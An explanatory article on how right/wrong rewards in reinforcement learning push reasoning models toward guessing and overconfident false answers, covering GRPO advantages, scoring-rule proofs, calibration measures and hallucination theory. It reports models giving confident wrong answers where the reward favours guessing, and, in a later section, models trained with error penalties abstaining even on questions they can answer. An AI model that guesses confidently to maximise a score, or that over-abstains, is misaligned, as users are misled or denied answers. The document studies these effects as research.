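# Guessing and overconfidence in reasoning models trained on right/wrong rewards

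## How reasoning models are trained and what counts as a guess

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long stretch of working, called the reasoning chain, before giving a final answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, each response earns a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. On problems in maths, logic and programming, the usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, whether a wrong answer or an admission that the model doesn't know.

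Many researchers suspect that this rule teaches models to guess, and to sound sure while guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that most of the benchmarks developers use to compare models also encourage guessing, because they count only correct answers. Together, these claims make up the grading-incentive account, the view that models keep producing confident falsehoods because training and evaluation reward guessing over abstaining. It is hard to tell whether right/wrong rewards cause guessing and overconfidence, or how much of reasoning models' false output they explain. One reason is that "guess", "hallucination" and "overconfidence" name different things. Another is that the reward is only one of several influences on a finished model.

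### From raw text to a reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network that starts with random settings learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open family from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Most of what a model knows comes from this stage, but a model that has only been pretrained continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model completed it with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

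In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, which for a reasoning model include full reasoning chains. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. That model's fine-tuning set has about 2.3 million examples, and two earlier reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote many of the chains. The new model could pick up their habits about answering or abstaining at this stage, before it receives any reward.

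Preference tuning trains a model to favour the better of two responses to the same prompt. Human raters traditionally decided which was better, and Lambert describes the stage as largely a matter of style and of tastes that are hard to quantify. The Olmo team instead took the preferred response from a large model and the rejected one from a far smaller model of the same family, so that the difference between them reflected reasoning ability.

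The last stage in this recipe is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier open recipe, introduced the name. Older methods scored responses with a second model that imitated human preferences. RLVR instead uses a program that checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise.

Not all developers follow this order. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning after pretraining, with no fine-tuning in between. The K2-Horizon team trained five separate experts by reinforcement learning, merged them into one model and only then fine-tuned it on examples. One of those experts specialised in "instruction following with abstention", so reinforcement learning can include training on abstention. Not every reward depends on whether an answer is right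 or wrong. For general chat, the Olmo team had another language model grade each response on a scale from 0 to 1.

### One training step on one problem

A training problem might ask how many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The answer is 24. Following the settings in *DeepSeek-R1*, the training system samples 16 responses from the current model, with some randomness so that they differ. Each response contains a reasoning chain and then a final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference answer. The response receives a reward of 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise.

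Suppose that four responses end in 24, eleven end in some other number, and one ends in "I don't know". The average reward is 4/16, or 0.25. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now computes how far each response stands above or below its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.43, so the four correct responses each get an advantage of about +1.73, while the eleven wrong ones and the "I don't know" each get about −0.58. The algorithm then changes the model slightly, making text like the four correct responses more likely and text like the other twelve less likely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps, each with 32 questions.

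DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, but that reward cancels out of the comparison if all sixteen responses comply. DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning. Every token in a response receives the same reward, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains. A chain of reasoning that reaches 24 by luck therefore gets the same credit per response as a sound derivation, and so does any confident phrasing it contains.

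The advantages are more lopsided on hard problems. If only one response in sixteen gets the right number, its advantage is about +3.87, while the other fifteen get about −0.26 each. A rare lucky answer is therefore reinforced more strongly than a routine success. Ettinger and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation because it inflates the weight of questions that are too hard or too easy, but even without it, a lone success gets a larger advantage than a routine one. If all sixteen responses fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so it isn't penalized for guessing and would have gained nothing by abstaining.

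Some set-ups give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. If abstaining also earns −1, the GRPO formula gives exactly the same advantages as it would with a 1-or-0 reward, because it subtracts the average and rescales. A penalty can discourage guessing only if it doesn't apply to abstaining. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) propose a ternary reward in *Honesty over Accuracy*, with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a negative value for an error. They also point out that guessing is never worse than abstaining under the ordinary 1-or-0 reward, which follows from a short proof in scoring theory.

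The skills that RLVR improves depend on the kinds of answers it checks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model's score on the 2025 AIME from 70.7% to 78.1%, but the model's score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 37.0% to 30.9%. Training on maths problems can't be expected to teach a model birthdays and dates it doesn't know, and questions about such facts are common in hallucination tests.

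### Correct, wrong and abstained

A response to a factual question can be correct, wrong or an abstention. Abstaining means declining to give a definite answer because of uncertainty or missing information. It includes saying "I don't know" or asking for the missing detail, but not refusing on safety grounds. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, so two models with the same accuracy can differ widely in how often they answer wrongly.

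Imagine two models, A and B, that each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gets 55 wrong and abstains on 5. Model B gets 10 wrong and abstains on 50. Their accuracy is identical, yet a user of model A meets more than five times as many false answers. Kalai and colleagues measured a real contrast of this kind on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with two OpenAI models from 2025:

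| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 40% | 55% | 5% | 58% |
| B (invented) | 40% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to always make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 78% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. The two right-hand columns also show why a "hallucination rate" means little without its denominator. GPT-5-mini answered 21% of all questions wrongly, which is 57% of the answers it gave, and some benchmarks use other denominators.

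A hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a different wrong answer, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None declined to answer or asked for context.

A guess is a definite answer that a model gives when its chance of being right is low. Guesses that turn out correct aren't hallucinations, and some hallucinations aren't guesses in any useful sense. For example, a model may have learned a common error from its training text and repeat it with every internal sign of certainty. How low the chance must be for an answer to count as a guess depends on the stakes, since a wrong capacity limit for a lift might do much more harm than a wrong acronym.

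The last row of the table shows that GPT-5-mini almost never abstained when it was told to guess. Its correct answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong ones by about 56, so fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were right. Under the same instruction, o4-mini scored 20.2%, within two points of GPT-5-mini. The two models therefore seem able to answer about the same share of SimpleQA questions correctly, and the large gap in their errors without the instruction comes mostly from how often each one abstains.

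### Confidence and calibration

Abstention rates show what a model does when its chance of being right is low, but not how well it estimates that chance. To measure this, researchers compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. The comparison goes back to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days that a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. It is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

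The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort N answers into M bins by confidence, and for each bin B they compare the average confidence, conf(B), with the share of correct answers, acc(B). They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it, |B|:

ECE = Σ (|B| / N) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|, summed over the M bins

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses ten bins to calculate ECE, but two are enough to show how it works. If a model gives 100 answers, the first bin might hold 60 with an average confidence of 90%, of which 45 (75%) are correct, a gap of 0.15. The second bin would hold the other 40, with an average confidence of 60%, of which 20 (50%) are correct, a gap of 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. This model is overconfident in both bins, but an equally underconfident model would also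 score 0.13 because the formula takes absolute values. One has to look at the bins to tell whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

ECE can also be zero when a model's confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, as when the model gives every answer 65% confidence and is right 65% of the time. Kalai and colleagues give an extreme example, a model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence. It has no calibration error but hallucinates every time, so calibration error and hallucination rate can't be used as substitutes for each other.

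A model often states its confidence in writing, as a percentage or in words such as "almost certainly", and this is called its stated confidence. Researchers can also measure confidence by the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. In reasoning models, however, the chain has typically settled on an answer before the final line, and Damani and colleagues observe that this inflates the probability.

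### Guessing without overconfidence, and the reverse

Guessing concerns whether a model answers. Overconfidence means that it overestimates, or overstates, its chance of being right. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone.

A model with a 30% chance of getting a question right may answer it anyway and, when asked, report 30% confidence. It is guessing, but it is perfectly calibrated. Another model might abstain whenever its confidence is below 90%, but be 95% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time. Its threshold for answering is cautious enough, but its confidence estimates are too high. Penalizing errors would encourage the first model to abstain more often. It would do little for the second unless training also corrected the estimates, because the second model already answers only when its estimates justify it.

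Damani and colleagues define the binary correctness reward using only the model's answer and the reference answer, and conclude that it "incentivizes overconfident guessing". The incentive to guess follows from the formula, since a wrong answer and an abstention earn the same reward. Overconfidence needs a further explanation because the formula doesn't include confidence. A correct answer accompanied by "I'm about 40% sure" earns the full reward of 1, the same as one stated with certainty.

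Right/wrong rewards might also make a model sound more confident in two ways. All the tokens in a rewarded response share the credit, so training might reinforce confident wording that happens to accompany correct answers. Practice at always committing to an answer might also weaken any link between the model's doubt and how it expresses doubt. Unlike the incentive to guess, neither effect can be calculated from the reward, so finding out whether they occur requires experiments that measure stated confidence, not just how often models abstain.

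## Scoring theory: why a right/wrong reward never favours "I don't know"

Suppose an exam gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A candidate who guesses might gain a point and can't lose one, so leaving a blank is never the better choice. Kalai and colleagues prove a slightly stronger statement in their Observation 1.

### The best guess beats every abstention

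Suppose the plausible responses to a question include some abstentions, and the rest are definite answers. A binary grader scores each response 1 or 0, giving 0 to every abstention and 1 to at least one definite answer. The test-taker knows these rules but has only beliefs about which answers score 1. According to Observation 1, however well informed or absurd those beliefs are, some definite answer has a higher expected score than any abstention.

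The proof is short:

1. An abstention scores 0 whichever answer turns out to be correct, so its expected score is 0.
2. A definite answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, so its expected score equals the probability that the test-taker assigns to its being correct.
3. At least one answer on the list is certain to be correct, so these probabilities add up to at least 1. The list is finite, so they can't all be 0. At least one answer therefore has an expected score above 0 and beats every abstention.

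The expected gain from guessing can be tiny. If a model has no information about a stranger's birthday, naming any date earns 1/365 of a point on average (ignoring leap years), while answering "I don't know" earns nothing. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guessed would earn about 10 points and give about 3,640 false answers, but it would still outscore a model that always abstained.

The proof applies even to a perfectly calibrated model. If such a model assigns its guess a 1 in 365 chance of being right, it still scores best by naming a date, so better calibration doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Web search doesn't remove it either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, notes that binary grading still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer.

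The proof requires some definite answer to be correct. If a question has no correct answer and the grader gives 0 to every response, guessing and abstaining score the same. Some tests make "can't be determined" the correct option. The Bias Benchmark for QA, for example, asks who probably planted a bomb when the reader knows only that a Christian and a Muslim ran from the scene. Choosing "unknown" earns the point there, so the observation doesn't apply. A guess that is certain to be wrong also scores the same as abstaining, so for guesses in general, only the weaker claim by Mohamadi and colleagues holds, that guessing is never worse than abstaining.

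### How large a penalty makes abstaining worthwhile

Abstaining can win only if a wrong answer scores less than an abstention. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, which happens when

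p > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

Here t is the confidence threshold. To set a particular threshold, an examiner can solve the formula for L, which gives L = t/(1 − t), and deduct that amount for each error. The last two columns below apply each penalty to an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at p = 0.6 | Better choice at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
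| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The row with L = 0 is the ordinary right/wrong reward. Its threshold is zero, so any chance of being right justifies an answer. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for the 0.75 threshold as 2. The preprint's own formula gives 3, which is also the figure in the version that *Nature* published in 2026. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.

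Partial credit for abstaining works as well as a penalty for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns these into 1, 0 and −L, where L = t/(1 − t). This rescaling doesn't change which choice is best, so giving 75% credit for "I don't know" creates the same incentive as deducting 3 points for an error. Kalai and colleagues used the credit version in their experiments because they found it simpler to understand.

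The threshold also provides a test for overconfidence. A test-taker with accurate estimates who answers only when its confidence exceeds t should not average below zero, because each answer has a positive expected score. Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA questions to four leading models released in 2025 and stated the scoring rule in each question. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four averaged below zero and would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

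Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can either label an input or reject it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule in modern terms. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the system should give a label only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.8, so the system should give a label whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A right/wrong reward is equivalent to c = 1, because it penalises "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer, and the cut-off falls to zero.

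### How the incentive reaches a learning algorithm

The incentive affects a model in training through GRPO's advantages, which score each response relative to its group. The model itself doesn't calculate expected scores and choose between them.

Suppose that a model samples eight responses to one question. One is correct, two are "I don't know" and five are wrong. With a reward of 1 or 0, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331. With a ternary reward of +1 for correct, 0 for abstaining and −1 for wrong, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.707. The advantages are:

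| Response | Number of samples | Advantage, right/wrong reward | Advantage, ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +2.65 | +2.12 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | −0.38 | +0.71 |
| Wrong | 5 | −0.38 | −0.71 |

The right/wrong reward again gives "I don't know" the same score as a false answer. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the general formula for the advantages. If a share s of the group is correct, each correct response gets an advantage of √((1 − s)/s) and every other response gets −√(s/(1 − s)). These values depend only on the share of correct responses, so replacing the two abstentions with two more errors would leave every number in that column unchanged.

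Under the right/wrong reward, the algorithm discourages errors and abstentions equally, but it still favours answering over abstaining because only answering ever produces a correct response. In the example, the six definite answers have an average advantage of +0.13, even though five of them are wrong, while the two abstentions have −0.38, so the net push is towards answering. Under the ternary reward, the six answers average −0.24 and the abstentions +0.71, so the net push is towards abstaining.

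Both results agree with the threshold formula. The definite answers are right one time in six (about 0.17), which is above the threshold of 0 under the right/wrong reward and below the threshold of 0.5 under a penalty of 1.

### Questions the model never gets right

Under a right/wrong reward, the algorithm learns nothing from a question if every response in the group is wrong. The training system in *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, replaces such questions, and those where every response is right, with others.

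A ternary reward still provides a signal here if the group contains both errors and abstentions. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a group of two responses, one abstention and one wrong answer. If both earn −1, both have an advantage of 0. If the abstention earns 0 instead, its advantage under the GRPO formula is +1 and the wrong answer's is −1, so the model learns to abstain on a question it can't solve.

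Observation 1 covers any question with a correct answer, however obscure, but the incentive affects training only when a sampled guess is correct, which complicates the grading-incentive account. If each sample has a 1% chance of being correct, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct response and produce no update. On a question that the model can never solve, the right/wrong reward does not directly train it to stop saying "I don't know".

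If training still removes abstention on such questions, the change must spread from questions that the model sometimes gets right. This is plausible because the same parameters produce the responses to all questions. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this kind of spread in an experiment, though in the opposite direction.

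Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with penalties for errors on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering, measured across 500 easy questions, fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. The model still knew most of the answers, since it got 94% to 97% right when the researchers forced it to respond. When they repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so the penalties on hard questions had caused the model to abstain on easy ones.

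Che and colleagues didn't run the reverse test of whether right/wrong rewards on solvable questions eliminate abstention on unsolvable ones. Their result makes that outcome more plausible, but how far it happens in practice depends on the training data and can't be determined from the reward alone.

### Stated confidence earns nothing

The right/wrong reward ignores stated confidence, but Damani and colleagues make the reward depend on it by subtracting a penalty based on the Brier score, a measure from forecasting:

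reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and q is the model's stated confidence. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% gives an average reward of 0.09, and stating 90% gives −0.27. In general, the expected reward is highest when q equals the true chance of being right.

This reward corrects overconfidence without discouraging guesses. If a model has probability p of being right and states that confidence honestly, its answer earns p² on average. For any p above 0, this is more than the 0 it would earn by abstaining with q = 0. A model could therefore do best by guessing every birthday and adding that it is almost certainly wrong. The ternary reward, by contrast, discourages answers below the threshold, but a model that answers above it earns the same whatever confidence it states.

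So the theory predicts guessing directly, but it predicts overconfident wording only through side effects, such as the credit confident phrases get when they appear in correct answers. Over many samples, that credit should largely cancel out. If a phrase doesn't influence the final answer, the same reasoning succeeds equally often with and without it, so the training signal for that phrase averages to zero. The credit could still matter in a finite run, where chance differences don't cancel perfectly.

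Doubts that change what the model does next can affect its reward. When "I can't verify this" leads to "I don't know", it lowers the chance of a reward, so training makes that line of thought less likely. Training makes the same doubt more likely if it leads the model to recheck its working and fix a mistake. A right/wrong reward might therefore teach a model to doubt its working while reasoning but still finish with a firm answer. Whether that answer also sounds more certain than it should has to be measured.

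### Why training can miss the optimum

All these formulas identify the behaviour that earns the most reward, but training may stop short of it or lead to different behaviour. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives a partial guarantee for the right/wrong case. When GRPO includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the probability of a correct response settles above its starting level. That level may not be the highest possible, and the guarantee doesn't show whether the probability rose because the model answers more often or because its answers got better.

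With an error penalty, the algorithm can miss the intended threshold. Suppose a model abstains on seven of eight samples and answers once. The answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Since the gain and loss are equal, the algorithm encourages answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the examiner set L = 9 to require 90% confidence. Che and colleagues prove this for groups in which answers are rare.

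He, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that the size of the penalty has no effect in any group with only two different rewards. It matters only in groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions, which were rare in their training runs and became rarer. Once they stopped dividing by the standard deviation, they could train a single model to abstain more as the threshold stated in the prompt rose, which an earlier attempt had failed to do.

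The same cancellation affects models that rarely abstain. When a group contains correct and wrong answers but no abstentions, a ternary reward produces the same advantages as a right/wrong reward. It can't reinforce an "I don't know" that the model never samples, so a developer may first have to teach the model to abstain some other way.

A penalty for wrong answers can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) reports that models trained with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 often end up abstaining on every question. Che and colleagues explain that this can happen because models share parameters across questions, so losses on hard questions can lower the answer rate on easy ones. They prove that if a model had a separate setting for each question, training would bring it close to Chow's rule, answering above the threshold and abstaining below it.

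Recovery is then slow, because the update to the choice between answering and abstaining is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at a = 0.01. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, shrinks by the same factor, so it fails when recovery is slowest.

Even a reward that favours honest confidence can produce overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a very simple model to predict yes/no outcomes in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes". The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so the average reward was highest when the model stated the true rate. Under GRPO, the model still came to predict 99% for categories with a true rate above one half and 1% for those below, with an expected calibration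 error of 0.24.

Dividing by the standard deviation was again the cause. When a model leans towards "yes" and the outcome is "no", the rewards in the group are widely spread, so dividing by their standard deviation shrinks the penalty for having been too sure. Without the division, the calibration error was 0.002. In a second experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted the results of gene-editing experiments, and removing the division cut the error from 0.29 to 0.04. These models were rewarded for their stated probabilities, which doesn't happen in ordinary right/wrong training, so the result doesn't explain overconfidence in standard reasoning models. But a developer who adds a reward for honest confidence also needs to check how the algorithm processes it.

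## Learning theory: the 2025 argument that grading keeps hallucinations alive

Scoring theory can be used to calculate what a model gains by answering, given its beliefs, but it doesn't explain where false answers come from or why they persist despite years of work on removing them. Kalai and colleagues, three of them then at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, addressed both questions in their September 2025 preprint and revised the argument for *Nature* in April 2026. They prove that pretraining produces false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. They then argue that later training could remove these falsehoods, but that doing so would lower a model's scores on the benchmarks developers compete on.

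### Recognizing a false statement and producing one

The theorem connects producing false statements with a simpler task, telling true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues call this task "Is it valid?", or IIV. Half of the test examples are true statements from the same source as the training text, and half are false statements chosen at random from all plausible errors. Nobody has to train a separate classifier for this test. A language model gives every statement some probability, so one can label a statement valid if its probability is above a cut-off, which the theorem sets at 1/|E|. The result is

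err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
- err_iiv is the share of IIV test examples that the model labels wrongly.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements among all the plausible ones. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the ratio is small.
- δ compares the model with the source of its training text. It is the difference between the total probability that each gives to statements above the cut-off.

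The proof treats statements above and below the cut-off separately. A false statement above it makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Below the cut-off, the mistakes are true statements that the model labels invalid. Suppose these make up 30% of the source text. If δ is zero, the model must also give 30% of its probability to statements below the cut-off. True statements can receive little of that, because each gets at most 1/|E| and together they get at most |V|/|E|. So nearly all of the 30% must go to false statements.

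For example, suppose the source text answers a question about a stranger's birthday with the right date 90% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time, but the model's sample of that text doesn't include the stranger. One possible model abstains 10% of the time, as the source text does, and spreads the other 90% evenly over 365 dates, while another always abstains.

| | Copies the text's abstention rate | Always abstains |
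|---|---|---|
| Probability of "I don't know" | 10% | 100% |
| Probability of each date | 0.25% | 0% |
| err_iiv | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| δ | 0 | 0.90 |
| Lower bound on err | 0.895 | Below 0 |
| Actual err | 0.898 | 0 |

Both models misclassify the true date, which accounts for 0.45 of the IIV test. The model that matches the text must therefore produce false dates almost 90% of the time. The model that always abstains makes no errors but has a very large δ. The example also shows that adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because a model can learn how often people abstain without learning when it should.

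### Why pretraining leads to errors that later training could remove

Pretraining favours a small δ because it minimizes the average of −log(probability) over real text. If a model gives too little or too much total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling their probabilities up or down to correct the total lowers this loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the loss with respect to that scaling, so δ is zero wherever the loss has reached a minimum and the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. The model that always abstains is far from such a minimum, because the text usually has a date where the model predicts "I don't know".

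"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes δ as a measure of miscalibration, but it is a much weaker test than comparing confidence with accuracy at every confidence level. A model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would have a δ of zero, even with no information about which ones were true. Pretrained models often pass stricter tests too. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

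Kalai and colleagues nevertheless reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which answers what it can look up or compute and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, but according to the theorem, any model like it must have a large δ when it faces facts it can't learn. The *Nature* article accepts that well-trained assistants therefore "should be poorly calibrated". Calibration here refers to how closely the model imitates its training text, so the same assistant could still accurately estimate its chance of being right.

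### Facts that appear only once

A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in other text, so it has to guess unless it has seen the date. To estimate how many such facts a model has missed, Kalai and colleagues use a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If a collector catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%.

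For training text, the corresponding figure is the singleton rate, sr, the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once. With N training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, provided the questions come up in the same proportions as in the text. The facts that appear once are used to estimate how many others are missing from the text. The model may have memorized the ones that appear once, so the errors needn't fall on them. The approximation needs a lot of data. With δ at zero, the formula guarantees an error rate of only 8% for a million examples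 and 18% for 100 million.

The minimum can't be much higher in general, because a simple learner almost reaches it. Kalai and colleagues construct one in the *Nature* supplement that memorizes every answer in its training data. On unseen questions, it abstains as often as the source text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate.

A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, as expected for facts that texts repeat constantly, but they often invent book and article references, even though real ones also tend to appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

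Reasoning can fix some errors of this second kind. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. But longer reasoning can't help a model recover a birthday that wasn't in its training data.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the singleton result on small models by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Their simplest models were trained on 10,000 film records and chose each entry, such as a director or a year, based only on the entry before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

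Hallucination rose with the share of facts seen once, as the theory predicts, but the slope was half of what the birthday example suggests. At that slope, if 20% of facts were seen once, the hallucination rate would be about 10%. This needn't contradict the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the share of facts seen once. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the model and the data. They treated the theorem as a guide to which way the quantities should move and didn't strictly check the inequality.

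The theory also suggests that making a model less calibrated could reduce hallucination. To test this, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. Miscalibration rose, and hallucination fell by about 40%. With two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8% to 10%. Making a model less calibrated therefore does not reliably reduce hallucination.

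These experiments support the explanation of where false statements come from. They don't test the claim about grading, because none of them rewarded or penalized abstention. They also aren't a fully independent check. *PNAS*, which published the study in February 2026, lists two reviewers whose initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala.

### Why methods that reduce errors look like failures

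Post-training already removes many falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues argue that further progress is hard because of how developers judge the results. A method that replaces doubtful answers with "I don't know" will usually remove some lucky guesses along with the errors, so accuracy falls and the safer model looks worse on an accuracy benchmark. In their own experiment, checking two answers for consistency cut the errors of four leading models but also lowered their accuracy.

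A new hallucination benchmark wouldn't remove the incentive to guess by itself. The preprint compares guessing with chatbots' habit of opening replies with "Certainly". A developer can measure that habit with one test and train it away, because the opener has little effect on other scores. Abstaining lowers scores on nearly every major benchmark, so a single test that rewards it has little influence. Developers also use these scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so a preference for guessing could enter long before anyone compares finished models.

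Some claims in this argument are much better supported than others. The secure ones are that binary benchmarks reward guessing, which Observation 1 proves, and that most prominent benchmarks are binary, which Kalai and colleagues found in a survey.

The claim that developers select models on those benchmarks rests on indirect evidence. Google and OpenAI report scores on several of them when they release models, and Stanford's 2025 AI Index observed that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to become widely used. But a company can publish a score without choosing its models by it, and Kalai and colleagues present no records of how any company chose. One of their own examples is evidence against the claim, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than the older o4-mini on plain SimpleQA questions.

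Whether the training reward is binary is a separate question. A company could train a model with a ternary reward and then release the most accurate version, or train with a binary reward and release the most cautious version. Kalai and colleagues don't examine the reward used for any commercial model. In a summary on OpenAI's website, they write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", which attributes the effect to developers' choices. Vempala went further in a December 2025 talk on this work, saying that post-training penalizes "I don't know" as badly as errors. His evidence was that current evaluations are binary, which doesn't establish how companies calculate training rewards.

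Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes between the training reward, the selection of models and the decision about what to offer users. Changing benchmarks would affect the selection of models but not the decision about what to offer users. It would affect the training reward only where developers also train on benchmark problems, as some do with GSM8K, a set of school maths questions.

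Ravikumar still considers benchmark reform necessary, though not sufficient, and bases this partly on a 2024 theorem by Bastounis and colleagues about systems that answer all paraphrases of a question consistently. If such a system always answers, it must hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problems, and it can avoid this only by giving a form of "I don't know". Ravikumar doesn't claim that current models meet the theorem's conditions, and accepts that training for honesty has already narrowed the gap in deployed models. This happened while the main leaderboards still gave no credit for abstaining, so the leaderboards seem more likely to slow progress than to prevent it.

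### From the preprint to *Nature*

The main theorems are essentially the same in both versions, but the surrounding claims in the *Nature* version are closer to the evidence. The preprint's abstract says that "training and evaluation procedures" reward guessing. The *Nature* abstract instead names next-word prediction and accuracy-based evaluations, the two things the article analyses.

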